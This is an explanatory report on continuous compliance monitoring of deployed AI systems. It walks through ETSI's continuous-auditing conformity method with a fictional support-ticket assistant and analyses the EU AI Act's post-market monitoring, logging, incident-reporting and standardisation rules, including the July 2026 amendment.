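# Continuous compliance monitoring for deployed AI systems: what it would take to show conformity over time

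## What is continuous compliance monitoring, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Continuous compliance monitoring is the repeated, largely automated measurement of an AI system in use against the legal and technical requirements that apply to it, with records that show whether the system met them over time. The usual practice is to check a system once before release, and perhaps again after a year or more. The idea of continuous monitoring comes from financial auditing, where researchers described the first such systems around 1990, and a small literature has since applied it to AI. In January 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification for it, and several other proposals appeared that year.

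*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026) works through the example of an invented company, ACME, which builds an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent. The main danger is that names, email addresses or phone numbers turn up in summaries or logs where they do not belong, which could breach data protection law. ACME therefore scans its logs and a sample of outputs with one tool that recognises names and another that looks for the patterns of email addresses and phone numbers, then calculates the share of items that contain personal data. In July 2025 the share is 0.3%, below the 0.5% limit, and that month's report lists the system as conformant.

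Now suppose that six months have gone by. Any of five things could have put the assistant out of compliance:

- ACME updates it. The new version quotes more of each ticket in its summaries, and more phone numbers come along with the quotations.
- A supplier changes a component. If ACME rents its language model from another company, that company may swap the model behind the same interface while ACME's own code stays exactly as it was.
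- The inputs drift. The business starts selling in a new country, and tickets arrive with names and phone numbers in formats that the scanner does not recognise. The measured share can then fall while the real one rises.
- People use it for something new. Support agents discover that it will summarise anything, and start feeding it job applications.
- The rules change. If the limit drops to 0.2%, an assistant that passed at 0.3% now fails, though nobody has done anything differently.

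Only the update is something ACME does to the system itself, so retesting every new release would miss the other four. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, stresses new uses, because a model can start to produce non-compliant outputs as soon as users make requests that nobody anticipated, even if its code and configuration stay the same. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint about robots, focuses more on drift. If a warehouse robot's surroundings become too different from those of its certification tests, the old results are no longer a valid reference for it, even if the robot has not changed. In that case, the paper proposes certifying the robot again for the new conditions or redefining the conditions it may work in. Reducing its permissions would treat the robot as the source of the problem.

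### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from European product law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. ACME is both, because it built the assistant for its own support teams. If it sold the assistant to an airline, the airline would be the deployer and would hold the support tickets that ACME needs for its measurements.

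A conformity assessment is the procedure that determines whether a system meets specified requirements. The Act uses the term only for the requirements it places on high-risk systems (those in listed categories, such as recruitment tools). ETSI allows the requirements to come from any law, standard, contract or internal policy. The assessor, who judges the evidence, can be the provider itself, an outside auditor or a certification body.

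A metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a requirement, here the share of items in which the scanner finds personal data. The threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. Evidence means the logs, test results and measured values that support the finding. ACME requires that no personal data appear in clear text, yet even in this simple case its threshold allows one flagged item in two hundred. ETSI explains that detection tools raise false alarms, which often makes a limit of zero impractical. That seems sensible, but it means that a "conformant" system is one that has met the threshold, and in this example ACME's own engineers documented why 0.5% was an acceptable risk.

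### Who concludes what

Four activities tend to run together in this field, partly because the same log file can serve all of them.

| Activity | What it concludes | Who concludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | Whether the system does its job quickly, cheaply and with few errors | The engineers who run it |
| Compliance monitoring | Whether the measured values stay within the threshold for each requirement | Usually the provider, sometimes the deployer |
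| Continuous auditing | Whether the system is consistent with a norm or standard, on evidence gathered close to the event | An auditor, inside or outside the organisation |
| Continuous certification | Whether a certificate is still valid | A certification body |

An assistant that drafts excellent replies can still leak phone numbers, so good performance figures are weak evidence of compliance. Dussert points out that standard monitoring tools track delays, costs and errors but don't show whether a system meets regulatory requirements.

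The line between compliance monitoring and continuous auditing is less clear. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, define auditing as a structured process that assesses an entity's behaviour for consistency with relevant principles, regulations and norms. The entity can be a person, an organisation or a technical system, and the definition does not specify who assesses it. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, define continuous auditing as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors". Under that definition, the software finds deviations and a human auditor is still involved. They expect it to suit internal audit departments best, because it needs constant access to the system. They also quote an older definition, from the American Institute of Certified Public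 Accountants, that refers to independent auditors.

The ETSI document has "auditing" in its title, but in its self-assessment mode the provider acts as the auditing party and records its own status. By the table above, this is compliance monitoring. There is nothing wrong with that, but a system described as "continuously audited" may not have been examined by anyone outside the company.

How much of certification to automate is an open question. ETSI describes a "living certificate", where the certification body's computers read the evidence as it arrives and can trigger a renewal or a revocation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes a similar "live certification", in which the certificate is flagged or downgraded after a material change until a review takes place.

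EU law uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the provider's duty to collect and review experience from a system's use to find out whether the provider needs to correct something. This overlaps with compliance monitoring, but a provider could in principle do it by reading complaints.

### What "continuous" means

The word "continuous" covers at least three arrangements. Dussert's software uses a language model to score every response as it comes out. ACME scans once a week and whenever it deploys a new version. Some assessments run only after a trigger, such as significant drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. In accounting, *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) uses the phrase "continuously (i.e., daily)".

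Most recent proposals mix these. Eide and Holt run lightweight indicators all the time and run the full set of tests only when an indicator crosses a limit. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the AI Act's technical requirements into automated checks, matches the response to the signal. The mildest signals start an automated robustness test within four hours, stronger ones add a manual risk review within 48 hours, and the emergence of a new capability sends the system back to a full conformity assessment. Continuous monitoring in these proposals therefore mostly means watching for signs that a system needs a thorough examination, which still happens only occasionally.

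Eide and Holt also give the most explicit account of what such a lookout is looking at. Let *B* be the certified region, meaning the whole range of states and conditions that the certification covered, and let *S(t)* be the state of the system at time *t*. Compliance is then a matter of distance:

Δ(*t*) = inf over *b* in *B* of ‖*S(t)* − *b*‖

The distance is zero as long as the system stays inside the region. A small positive distance may fall within an agreed tolerance, and anything beyond that triggers a response fixed in advance. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can compute this distance directly. Operators have only proxies, such as error rates, sensor statistics and software version records, and someone must decide beforehand which of them count and how much each may change.

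### Where the idea came from

Minkkinen and colleagues date continuous auditing to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described the best-known early system, which AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for internal auditors of large, paperless, real-time systems. Vasarhelyi later explained that copies of management reports went to a separate workstation, where software extracted figures from them. For a billing system, these were the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the dollars billed. The software compared the figures with set standards and raised an alarm when one fell outside them. Experience suggested four levels of alarm, ranging from faults in the auditing system to warnings to top management of a serious crisis.

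Tests that auditors would normally have run once a year now ran every day. Vasarhelyi thought the method probably cost more to set up than a traditional audit but gave a deeper and more reliable examination. He also suspected that most organisations lacked the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds well, a difficulty that also arises with AI systems. The method still spread. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it.

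Continuous monitoring was next applied to security, mainly to certify cloud services. *EMERALD* (2025) traces that work from 2016 through MEDINA, an EU project that set up a common framework for continuous auditing. Many early schemes needed a test built specifically for each type of evidence, and MEDINA did not settle how to collect evidence uniformly across all the layers of a service. *A Continuous Risk Assessment Methodology for Cloud Infrastructures* (2022) identifies a more basic problem, how to decide whether a set of measurements is enough to prove that a service meets a requirement. The same problem arises with AI systems, where it is harder to solve.

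Software teams arrived at a similar idea because a compliance check at the end of a project delays every release. De Pauw (2026), a consultant, argues in the essay *Continuous Compliance* that engineers should read the regulation themselves, derive controls from it and put those controls on the same work list as new features. *Governance-as-Code* applies this approach to generative AI, with machine-readable rules that a program evaluates before deployment, at release and while the system runs.

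Mökander and colleagues read the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, though the draft doesn't use auditors' terms. They take the assessment before release to cover mainly a system's purpose and code, and monitoring after release to add the effects of its outputs. A year later, Minkkinen and colleagues made the link to continuous auditing explicit and scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks on six criteria, including automation and regular repetition. Eighteen met two criteria or fewer, and another ten met three or four.

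They also warned against borrowing accounting systems unchanged, because those systems track purchase orders and invoices. In Vasarhelyi's billing example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those rejected, adjusted for any change in those held back. A difference larger than the expected variance means something is wrong. There is no such equation for checking whether a summary is fair or a reply is misleading.

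### The case for it, and the case for leaving things as they are

Dussert, arguing for continuous monitoring, calls present practice a "compliance fiction", the illusion that a system that complied when it was evaluated still complies at a later date. ETSI makes much the same point in milder terms, and Minkkinen and colleagues add that AI systems operate and change much faster than auditors can complete their usual procedures. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day of the year, then on average a yearly audit finds it after six months and a weekly scan finds it after three and a half days, provided the scan can detect it.

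Dussert's word "fiction" is a little unfair to auditors, who do not certify that a system will stay compliant. Even the 2021 draft of the AI Act limited certificates to five years and provided for periodic audits in between. Dussert argues well that assessed systems can lapse unnoticed, but she does not measure how often they do. Her experiments test how well small language models judge compliance.

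One argument against continuous monitoring is that many AI systems hardly change. Minkkinen and colleagues accept that many use fairly static models with periodic updates, and ETSI concedes that a snapshot may be enough for static or slowly evolving systems. For these systems, periodic audits, change control (nobody alters the system without a review and, if necessary, a new test) and a duty to report incidents might be enough. Change control would cover ACME's own updates, and also the supplier's if the contract requires the supplier to give notice or lets ACME stay on a fixed version. New rules usually come with a starting date, so a lawyer can catch them. Clear instructions to staff would prevent some of the new uses, though probably not all.

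The remaining problem is drift, which this approach can detect only through incident reports, and those depend on someone noticing the failure. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund will complain, but nobody notices a phone number in a log file until someone steals the file. The visibility of failures therefore seems to matter about as much as how fast the system changes, and a stable system whose failures go unnoticed is a poor candidate for being left alone between audits.

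Continuous monitoring has other problems besides the start-up cost. Vasarhelyi noted that software probes can slow down the system they watch. Minkkinen and colleagues raise the possibility of an infinite regress, in which each automated auditor needs its own auditor. They advise keeping the monitoring software simple and transparent enough for people to check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes what looks like the most workable compromise, setting the pace of review for each claim separately instead of for the whole system. Things that change slowly are reviewed once or twice a year, events such as releases and incidents trigger additional reviews, and automated monitoring covers what changes fastest, such as configurations, drift and user behaviour. ACME might confirm once a year that somebody is responsible for privacy, but scan for leaks every week. The scheme's weak point is deciding when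 an alarm should lead to a new assessment. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds for deciding when a discrepancy matters, but AI auditors do not yet agree on, for instance, how large a change in a model's capabilities should require a new certificate.

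## What does the law already require after release?

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI systems that are already in use, and its text includes the phrase "continuous compliance". The Act was adopted in 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised it in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems. ACME's support assistant probably isn't high-risk, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering customers' tickets, but the list does include recruitment. Suppose ACME notices its staff feeding job applications to the assistant, turns it into a tool that ranks applicants, and sells the tool to other employers. ACME is now the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers are the deployers.

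### What Article 72 obliges a provider to do

*Article 72*, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces as amended, sets out the Act's rule on post-market monitoring. It requires ACME to set up a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects, documents and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime. ACME must be able to use the data to evaluate whether the tool continuously complies with the Act's technical requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. Where relevant, ACME must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the tool's technical documentation.

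A provider that merely waits for complaints is therefore not doing enough, because it isn't collecting anything actively. Beyond that, the article leaves a great deal open:

- It sets no minimum frequency. The word "continuous" describes the compliance and not the evaluation, so ACME could analyse its data every three months and argue that it had evaluated whether the tool complied throughout.
- It names no metrics or thresholds. ACME decides which numbers count as evidence of, say, adequate human oversight.
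- It does not require ACME to publish its results or send them to anyone. Authorities can demand documentation and logs, but ACME can wait until they ask.

The duty can arguably be read more strictly. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and a tool that ranks thousands of applicants a day can do a lot of damage in three months. The stricter reading seems better for a tool like ACME's, but it relies more on the article's purpose than on its wording, and another provider's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

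Article 72 is also limited to compliance with the Act's own technical requirements. The 0.5% limit on personal data in ACME's support assistant came from data protection law, so Article 72 alone would not make ACME check whether the assistant stays within it. The article doesn't guarantee ACME the data it needs either, because it refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. It excludes law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data, so a company that sells software to the police may have the least information about the uses where mistakes are most serious.

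### The duties around it

Several other articles fill in part of what Article 72 leaves out. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life, with regular reviews that draw on the monitoring data. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance, but this testing takes place during development and, in any event, before release. The Act doesn't require the provider to define such metrics or thresholds for monitoring after release. ACME would be sensible to use the same metrics there, and an inspector would probably ask why if it didn't.

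Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Say ACME declares that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters in 90% of cases. If agreement drops to 80% because applicants have started writing their CVs differently, ACME has a problem under Article 15, even though it hasn't changed the tool. The declared level is the closest the Act comes to a threshold that applies after release, although ACME chose both the metric and the level.

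#### Logs and procedures

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications (changes after release that can require a new assessment), and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty.

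Six months is a short time to keep logs for anyone who wants to show compliance over time. If an auditor arrives in July 2029 to check the figures ACME reported for January 2028, ACME may have lawfully deleted the logs behind them. ACME must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but no one can recalculate a result from the monitoring plan it contains. Keeping logs for longer increases the privacy risk, because a recruitment tool's logs contain a lot of personal data.

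Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning a set of written policies and procedures for staying compliant. These must cover post-market monitoring, incident reports, and tests before, during and after development, including how often the tests are run. ACME must therefore write down how often it will test. It chooses the frequency itself, but an auditor can check whether it keeps to that schedule. The amended Act requires less of smaller organisations, and small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may follow some parts in a simplified form.

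#### What deployers and suppliers owe the provider

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. ACME writes the instructions, so it can use them to ask deployers for the figures it wants.

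Data on applicants' ethnicity will still be hard to get, but it is needed to find out whether the tool ranks members of an ethnic minority lower than equally qualified applicants. The European Union's amendment allows deployers as well as providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. Whoever holds the data may not pass it on, so an employer could run the check itself but could not send the underlying records to ACME. It might work for ACME to supply the test and for the employer to return only the totals.

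ACME also depends on the company that supplies its language model. The Act requires a written agreement between them that specifies the information, technical access and other help ACME needs to comply, and the amendment added fines for breaches. The provision does not expressly mention notice before the supplier replaces the model, so ACME should put a notice requirement in the contract.

#### Incident reports

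Article 73 sets the firmest deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

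Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by ACME's tool would count. But such discrimination tends to show up only in statistics over many applicants, and the outer deadline for reporting it runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. A provider that measures little will rarely have anything to report. The reporting duty therefore works as intended only if the monitoring is good, and the Act leaves the quality of monitoring largely to the provider.

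### Who assesses the system, and what follows a certificate

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In this procedure, called internal control, ACME verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that the design process and the monitoring are consistent with that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to review the tool before release or at set intervals afterwards. Public authorities can investigate if they decide to.

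The other procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess systems under the Act. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems (such as remote face recognition) may need one. Their providers can choose internal control instead if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices or lifts follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.

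A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can obtain access to training and test data. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in products. While the certificate is valid, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still applies its quality management system, and it may run additional tests on the AI system. Since the amendment, this surveillance also covers AI in products. The Act does not define "periodic", and because the tests are optional, a notified body could in principle base every audit on paperwork alone.

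Supervisors can demand more. The European Union's amendment makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to give access to its systems and retain data, and can appoint independent auditors to help monitor compliance. These powers could support something close to continuous outside auditing, but the Office has to use them case by case.

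### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply to the listed uses, including ACME's, from 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were late.

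The amendment also weakened the rule on monitoring plans. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, including a list of the elements every plan must contain. The amended article calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and the amendment's preamble describes the template as voluntary. Providers of listed systems are now due to receive the template three months before their duties begin, instead of six.

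According to the preamble, dropping the binding template lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. This is a fair argument about metrics, since a lift and a recruitment tool have little in common, but it is weaker for the plan's structure. A template could require every provider to state its metrics, thresholds and monitoring frequency without prescribing any of them. Authorities may now receive plans that are hard to compare.

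The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, but not Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and incident reporting, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* accordingly lists both obligations as applicable to AI in most regulated products since 2 August 2026. The practical effect is unclear, because the classification rules for those products and the requirements against which a provider would evaluate compliance do not apply until August 2028.

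The exemption for older systems may matter more. If ACME lawfully sells the first copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Drift alone does not end the exemption. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid improving an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

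Robots will largely be covered by a different law. The amendment removes machinery from the products the Act's requirements apply to directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those on monitoring and incident reports, to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The duty to monitor a warehouse robot like the one in Eide and Holt's example would therefore probably come from the machinery law.

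### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general language into something engineers can follow. Private standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard for compatibility with the Act and, if it passes, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

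Work on the harmonised standards has gone slowly. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025. The standards organisations missed both deadlines. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared and the rest were still in development.

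That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by the standard's publishers, CEN and CENELEC, says it contains requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector.

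EN 18286 is a useful starting point for continuous monitoring because quality management includes monitoring procedures. But it is a standard for organisations, so a company can follow it faithfully while its ranking tool drifts, although good procedures should make it more likely that somebody notices. The scope of the legal presumption is also a little unclear. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The amended Act, however, refers to standards that give a presumption for the section containing Article 17 as well.

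The missing standards affect whether manufacturers need outside checks. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements, so a standard on quality management alone will not be enough.

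The process for developing the remaining standards is in dispute. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. These standards may answer many of the questions that Article 72 leaves open, so it matters who can see how the organisations write them.

### General-purpose models and US federal agencies

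The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation up to date. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. These models undergo no conformity assessment and receive no certificate. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

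Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice agree, with some exceptions, to update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. Article 72 sets no such minimum frequency. Signatories must also decide who inside the company does the monitoring. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The Act's provisions on high-risk systems do not separate the people who run a system from the people who check it as explicitly. However, the Code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026.

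The closest equivalent for U.S. federal agencies is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems and have people review them periodically, looking for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or the context of its use. If a system does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver.

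The memorandum places the monitoring duty on the organisation that uses the system, which has the operational data, while the AI Act places the main duty on the provider, which often has to ask for that data. But the memorandum does not bind private companies, and like Article 72 it does not set a monitoring interval. Its 2024 predecessor required a human review at least once a year.

### Which parts are law, and which are proposal

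The table compares the main parts of continuous monitoring with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once those rules apply.

| Part of continuous monitoring | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Collecting and analysing data during use | Required |
| Automatic logs | Required, normally with at least six months' retention |
| Metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Required for tests before release, but not expressly for monitoring |
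| A testing schedule | Required, but the provider chooses the frequency |
| Automated measurement of compliance | Proposal |
| Regular outside audits | Required only where a notified body is involved |
| Measurements that an outside assessor receives as they arise | Proposal |
| A certificate whose status follows the measurements | Proposal |

A company in ACME's position could probably meet its legal duties with a sensible plan, well-kept logs and a quarterly review by its own staff. The voluntary ETSI specification goes well beyond this. Under the Act, it may be most useful for filling in the monitoring plan, because a provider has to choose metrics and frequencies and the Commission's guidance is not due until September 2027.

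## How would a continuous conformity assessment run, step by step?

ETSI's specification, TS 104 008, sets out a method called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presented the method as support for the AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring. The specification proposes it as one way to meet the Act's intent and acknowledges that the Act does not require it. Because the specification isn't a harmonised standard, a provider gains no presumption of conformity by following it. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

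The method has six steps. A provider carries out the first two before monitoring begins and returns to them when something significant changes. The other four repeat for as long as the system is in use.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Laws, standards, contracts, internal policies | One list of requirements | The provider |
| Operationalisation | That list, facts about the system, earlier results | Metrics, thresholds, methods and frequencies | The provider; an outside auditor may check them |
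| Evidence gathering | Logs, outputs, model parameters, test results | Measured values | The provider, whose software does the work |
| Comparison | Measured values and thresholds | Findings, including any failures | The provider, whose software does the work |
| Reporting | Findings | A report with a status and links to the evidence | The provider writes it; who confirms the status depends on the type of assessment |
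| Follow-up | The status and any failures | Corrections, which the next cycle checks | The provider |

ETSI adapted these steps from ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems. In an ordinary audit, auditors interview staff, watch them work and read documents over a fixed period, then judge what counts as a failure. In ETSI's version, software does the collecting and comparing, so most of the judgement goes into the set-up. Mistakes made there can last longer than an auditor's misreading of a document in a single audit, because a badly chosen metric produces a wrong result every week until someone notices.

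### Scoping: which rules apply

ACME starts by listing every rule that applies to its support assistant, including those from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If two rules conflict, binding law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policy. ETSI calls the resulting document the conformity specification. In ETSI's example, the only entry is that outputs and logs must not contain personal data in clear text. ACME's compliance department is responsible for the specification.

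The entry cites Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to design data protection into their systems. It also cites Article 15 of the AI Act, which is an odd choice because that article applies only to high-risk systems. ACME can adopt it voluntarily, but anyone who later sees "EU AI Act Art. 15" in a report marked "conformant" could easily conclude that the assistant has passed an assessment under the Act.

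ETSI also sets conditions for what goes on the list. Each source document should be translatable into practical steps, yield metrics and allow continuous auditing, and the list has to cover the essential legal requirements. These conditions can conflict, since a requirement such as effective human oversight is essential but hard to express as a number. ETSI assumes that providers can translate the chosen rules into metrics for any type of AI system, and offers no procedure for rules that are hard to translate. Knoblauch, one of the method's developers, acknowledges in the conference slides *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (2023) that some assessment remains manual, that the translation into metrics can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality are not measurable. A careful provider would record which rules it left out and check them some other way.

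### Operationalisation: from a rule to a number

Operationalisation turns each rule into something software can check. The provider identifies the qualities at stake, lists the risks to each, and writes requirements that address those risks. It then attaches at least one metric to each requirement and defines how to measure it. ETSI also requires the provider to state how often each check runs, to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and context, and to set how long it will keep the evidence. For ACME, scoping and operationalisation together produce five linked records.

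| Record | Content | ACME department responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity specification | No clear-text personal data in outputs or logs | Compliance |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy, and accountability (being able to prove that the system works correctly) | Compliance |
| Requirement | The same rule, checked weekly and at every deployment | Compliance |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which the scan detects personal data; at most 0.5% | Quality engineering |
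| Measurement | Two automatic scanners, run over production logs and a sample of outputs; evidence kept for 180 days | The engineers who deploy and run the model |

Even this simple case involves some questionable choices. A polite draft reply begins with the customer's name, which a scanner that recognises names would presumably flag. If the measured rate is only 0.3%, either the assistant rarely uses names or someone has configured the scanner to ignore greetings. ETSI doesn't say which. Ignoring greetings would be reasonable, but it would be a decision about what counts as a leak, so an auditor would want it documented.

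The metric also combines log entries with outputs, which could hide a serious fault. Suppose the scan covers 100,000 log entries, of which 200 contain personal data, and 1,000 sampled outputs, of which 100 do. The combined rate is 300 out of 101,000, or about 0.3%, so the assistant passes even though one in ten sampled outputs contains personal data. ACME could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for log entries and outputs.

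ETSI also lets the provider accept a risk instead of reducing it, which removes the risk from the assessment before anyone measures it. Every system must have a named risk owner with the authority to make that choice. Accepting risks is common and often reasonable, but a report that lists only the measured requirements will not show how many risks the owner accepted.

Before monitoring starts, stakeholders review and approve the whole set-up. They approve it again only if the system, its data or the applicable requirements change significantly. ETSI defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in the system, which includes the customers whose phone numbers might leak. It does not say whose approval is necessary or what happens if somebody objects. So when ACME assesses itself, the people who approve the 0.5% limit could all be ACME employees.

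### The file that configures the checks

The provider keeps the results of operationalisation in a single machine-readable file, the operationalisation specification. Each record in the file has standard fields, such as a name, the person or department responsible, a confidentiality flag, and the address where software can find the record or run the check. Each record also points to the one it came from, so an auditor can trace a measured value back to the GDPR.

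The assessment software reads this file as its configuration. If the limit drops from 0.5% to 0.2%, ACME edits one value and gets the change approved, and the next scan applies the new limit. The human-readable explanation comes from the same file, so the documented check should match the actual one. ETSI also requires version control, which would let an auditor see whether somebody raised a limit shortly before the system would have failed.

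ETSI prescribes what the file must contain but not its format, so an auditor with ten clients might need software to read ten different formats. Providers can also mark records as confidential. In the example, ACME marks the measurement record as confidential but not the metric, so an outsider without special access could learn that the limit is 0.5% but not how the scan works.

### What starts a check

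Every assessment cycle begins with a trigger the provider defined in advance. Some triggers are planned, such as a weekly schedule or a system update, and others respond to events such as drift. All triggers start the same sequence of measurement, comparison and reporting.

Providers choose most of their own triggers and frequencies, but ETSI fixes one for everybody, which is that an assessment runs every time the provider deploys a new model. This is a sensible minimum, but it has gaps that ACME would need to fill:

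- ACME might change the assistant's written instructions so that it quotes more of each ticket, without touching the model. That counts as a system update, so it triggers a check only if ACME has listed such updates as a trigger.
- If the supplier swaps the language model behind the same interface, ACME has deployed nothing. The weekly scan might catch the effect up to seven days later.
- The example's scan reads production logs and sampled outputs. At the moment of deployment, these contain only the old version's work. ACME would have to run the new version on a set of test tickets first, or scan again after a day or so of use.

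ETSI allows test suites as a source of measurements, so ACME could close the last gap within the method. But the specification doesn't require a new model to pass before it receives customers' tickets, so a provider that wants to hold a model back until it passes has to build that step itself.

### Evidence, comparison and the "conformant" report

Once a trigger fires, software collects the evidence. During development, this can include training data samples, code, settings and test results. During operation, it can include inputs and outputs, error rates, security logs, incident reports and records of changes. Some of these give a value once parsed, while others first need a series of tests. For ACME, the result is a single value, the leak rate.

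The software then compares this value with the threshold in the file. No one has to interpret anything, so the comparison is fast and consistent, but 0.49% passes and 0.51% fails even if the difference matters little to the people whose data leaked.

ETSI's sample report for July 2025 lists the requirement, metric and measurement behind the "conformant" status and links the 0.3% result to one evidence file, so a reader can trace the result to its source. However, the report does not give the number of items scanned. A 0.3% result would mean three flagged items in a scan of 1,000, or 300 in a scan of 100,000. The report also omits how often the scanners miss personal data or raise false alarms, so the true leak rate could be higher or lower than 0.3%.

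It is also unclear how the weekly scans were combined into one monthly figure. If ACME processed the same number of tickets each week and measured 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.9%, the average would be 0.3%. The month would pass, even though the assistant was well over the limit in the final week and may have been getting worse.

ETSI's own rules require more than this. The provider must identify known sources of uncertainty and should quantify or otherwise document how much the results vary. If the measuring tool contains AI, the provider must cover that component too. ACME's name scanner is such a component, yet the example's measurement record contains nothing about its errors. The example is not a binding part of the specification, but companies new to the method are likely to copy it.

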